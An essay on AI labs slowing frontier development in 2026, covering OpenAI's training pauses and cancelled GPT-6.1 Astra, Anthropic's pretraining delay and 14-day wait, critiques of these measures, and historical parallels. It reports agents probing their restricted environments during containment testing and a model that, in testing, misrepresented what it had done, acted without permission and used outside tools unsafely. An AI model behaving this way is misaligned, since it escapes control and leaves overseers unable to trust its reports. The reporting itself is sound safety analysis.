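People seem to have paid attention because he resigned. Two current Anthropic employees agreed with him in public and kept their jobs. Hubinger's reply was arguably the more damaging statement, given his position, but it made news as a response to a resignation.

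### The model that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models a second time in September, after another failure of containment, and resumed on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. The work also benefited people outside OpenAI. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites depend on, and Brotli's developers have since published a corrected version, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

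OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model due for release in October that could do more than its predecessor without human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that in testing the model was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. The company told Ha (2026), in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

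At the time, Anthropic cut the price of its mid-range Sonnet model by a third with the launch of Claude 5.5, according to Auton AI News' weekly roundup *This Week in AI* (2026), which presents the cut as a bid for business customers. The cut shows that a rival was ready to serve any customer OpenAI disappointed. It isn't evidence that Anthropic sped up because OpenAI had slowed down, since Anthropic can't have developed and priced a model in response to a cancellation a few days old.

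The most obvious substitute for GPT-6.1 Astra was OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had. By cancelling the release, OpenAI gave up an improvement and perhaps some sales, but it kept what it had learned from training the model. The company said it would concentrate on making future models safer, and it expected those models to be even more capable. A deceptive model also makes a poor product, so commercial self-interest might explain part of the decision.

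### Anthropic's 14 days and six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is a better example of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which followed failures that the company could hardly ignore.

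He also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it immediately. According to Parekh, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

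The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day waits are almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude will take AI past the point where Anthropic can stop it. A 14-day wait for each generation would then delay the disaster by only 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, but he now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

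Häggström acknowledges that even 84 days is an overestimate, because it assumes that researchers make no progress during the wait. If a new model would make them twice as fast, waiting two weeks for it would delay progress by only one week, or six weeks over six generations.

Amodei doesn't claim much more for the wait. He calls it a "first small step" and an experiment, and he wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström's deeper objection is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait on its own. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do. He sides with a position known as SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin defended it in reply.

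That principle is persuasive if stopping delays the outcome. If rivals would reach the same point almost as soon, a longer wait at Anthropic would mainly delay Anthropic. But that is also a reason to doubt that a 14-day wait by one company does much good, except to show that a company can follow such a rule and stay in business.

The training delay is more substantial. Amodei argues that six weeks is a lot in such a close race. By his figures, it is roughly an eighth to a quarter of the American lead over China, and a larger share of the usual gap between American companies. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as it used to, six weeks of progress now would once have taken more than eleven. The actual setback is smaller, because the company can keep improving its existing models and planning the next run while it waits.

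Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement; Ortutay reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading in a stock that had been public for less than two weeks proves very little, and buyers may have been reacting to other news. Still, if investors reliably punished companies for slowing down, one would expect the shares to have fallen.

Rivals' response is still unknown. By 5 December they had had less than a week to react, and a company that decided to speed up wouldn't necessarily say so. January will be more informative, since Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety. That decision will be much harder if a competitor has pulled ahead by then.

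### How quickly others filled the gap

| What somebody held back | How soon someone else supplied it | Who did |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that fission releases neutrons, 1939 | Weeks | Joliot's team |
| Fermi's graphite measurement, 1940 | Germany never acted on a correct one | Nobody |
| The full GPT-2, 2019 | Six months | Two graduate students |
| The first Claude, 2022 | A few months | OpenAI |
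| OpenAI's training, August 2026 | No sign that its closest rival exploited the pause | Anthropic paused too |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | Too early to tell | |

Others closed the gap fastest when several groups were close to the same result and could all see its value. Any physicist who heard about fission would think of looking for neutrons, and after OpenAI announced GPT-2, anyone with enough computing power knew what to build. Graphite was different because rivals had to get a difficult measurement right with no published result to check it against. An AI researcher who knows why a promising method fails at scale, or how to fix it, may also be able to slow rivals by withholding that knowledge.

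Restraint has had the least visible effect through lost labour. In none of the cases here did a frontier project visibly slow because someone quit. The largest withdrawal of capability researchers was Anthropic's transfer of its own staff, which the company's leaders ordered. The effect might well be different if many researchers left at once, but that hasn't happened.

Withholding knowledge worked once, under unusual conditions. Only a few people knew the withheld number, they had a common enemy, and war soon cut off most scientific contact. The 1939 attempt to keep fission results secret failed because it needed the agreement of physicists in Paris, who had their own reasons to publish. AI companies routinely keep secrets from each other, but researchers who change jobs take much of what they know with them.

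Public attention works much faster, and Coxon's resignation is the best recent example. But its direction is hard to control, as Szilard also found. In the summer of 1939, a few months after his first attempt at secrecy failed, he helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee on uranium, the first official step towards an American bomb.
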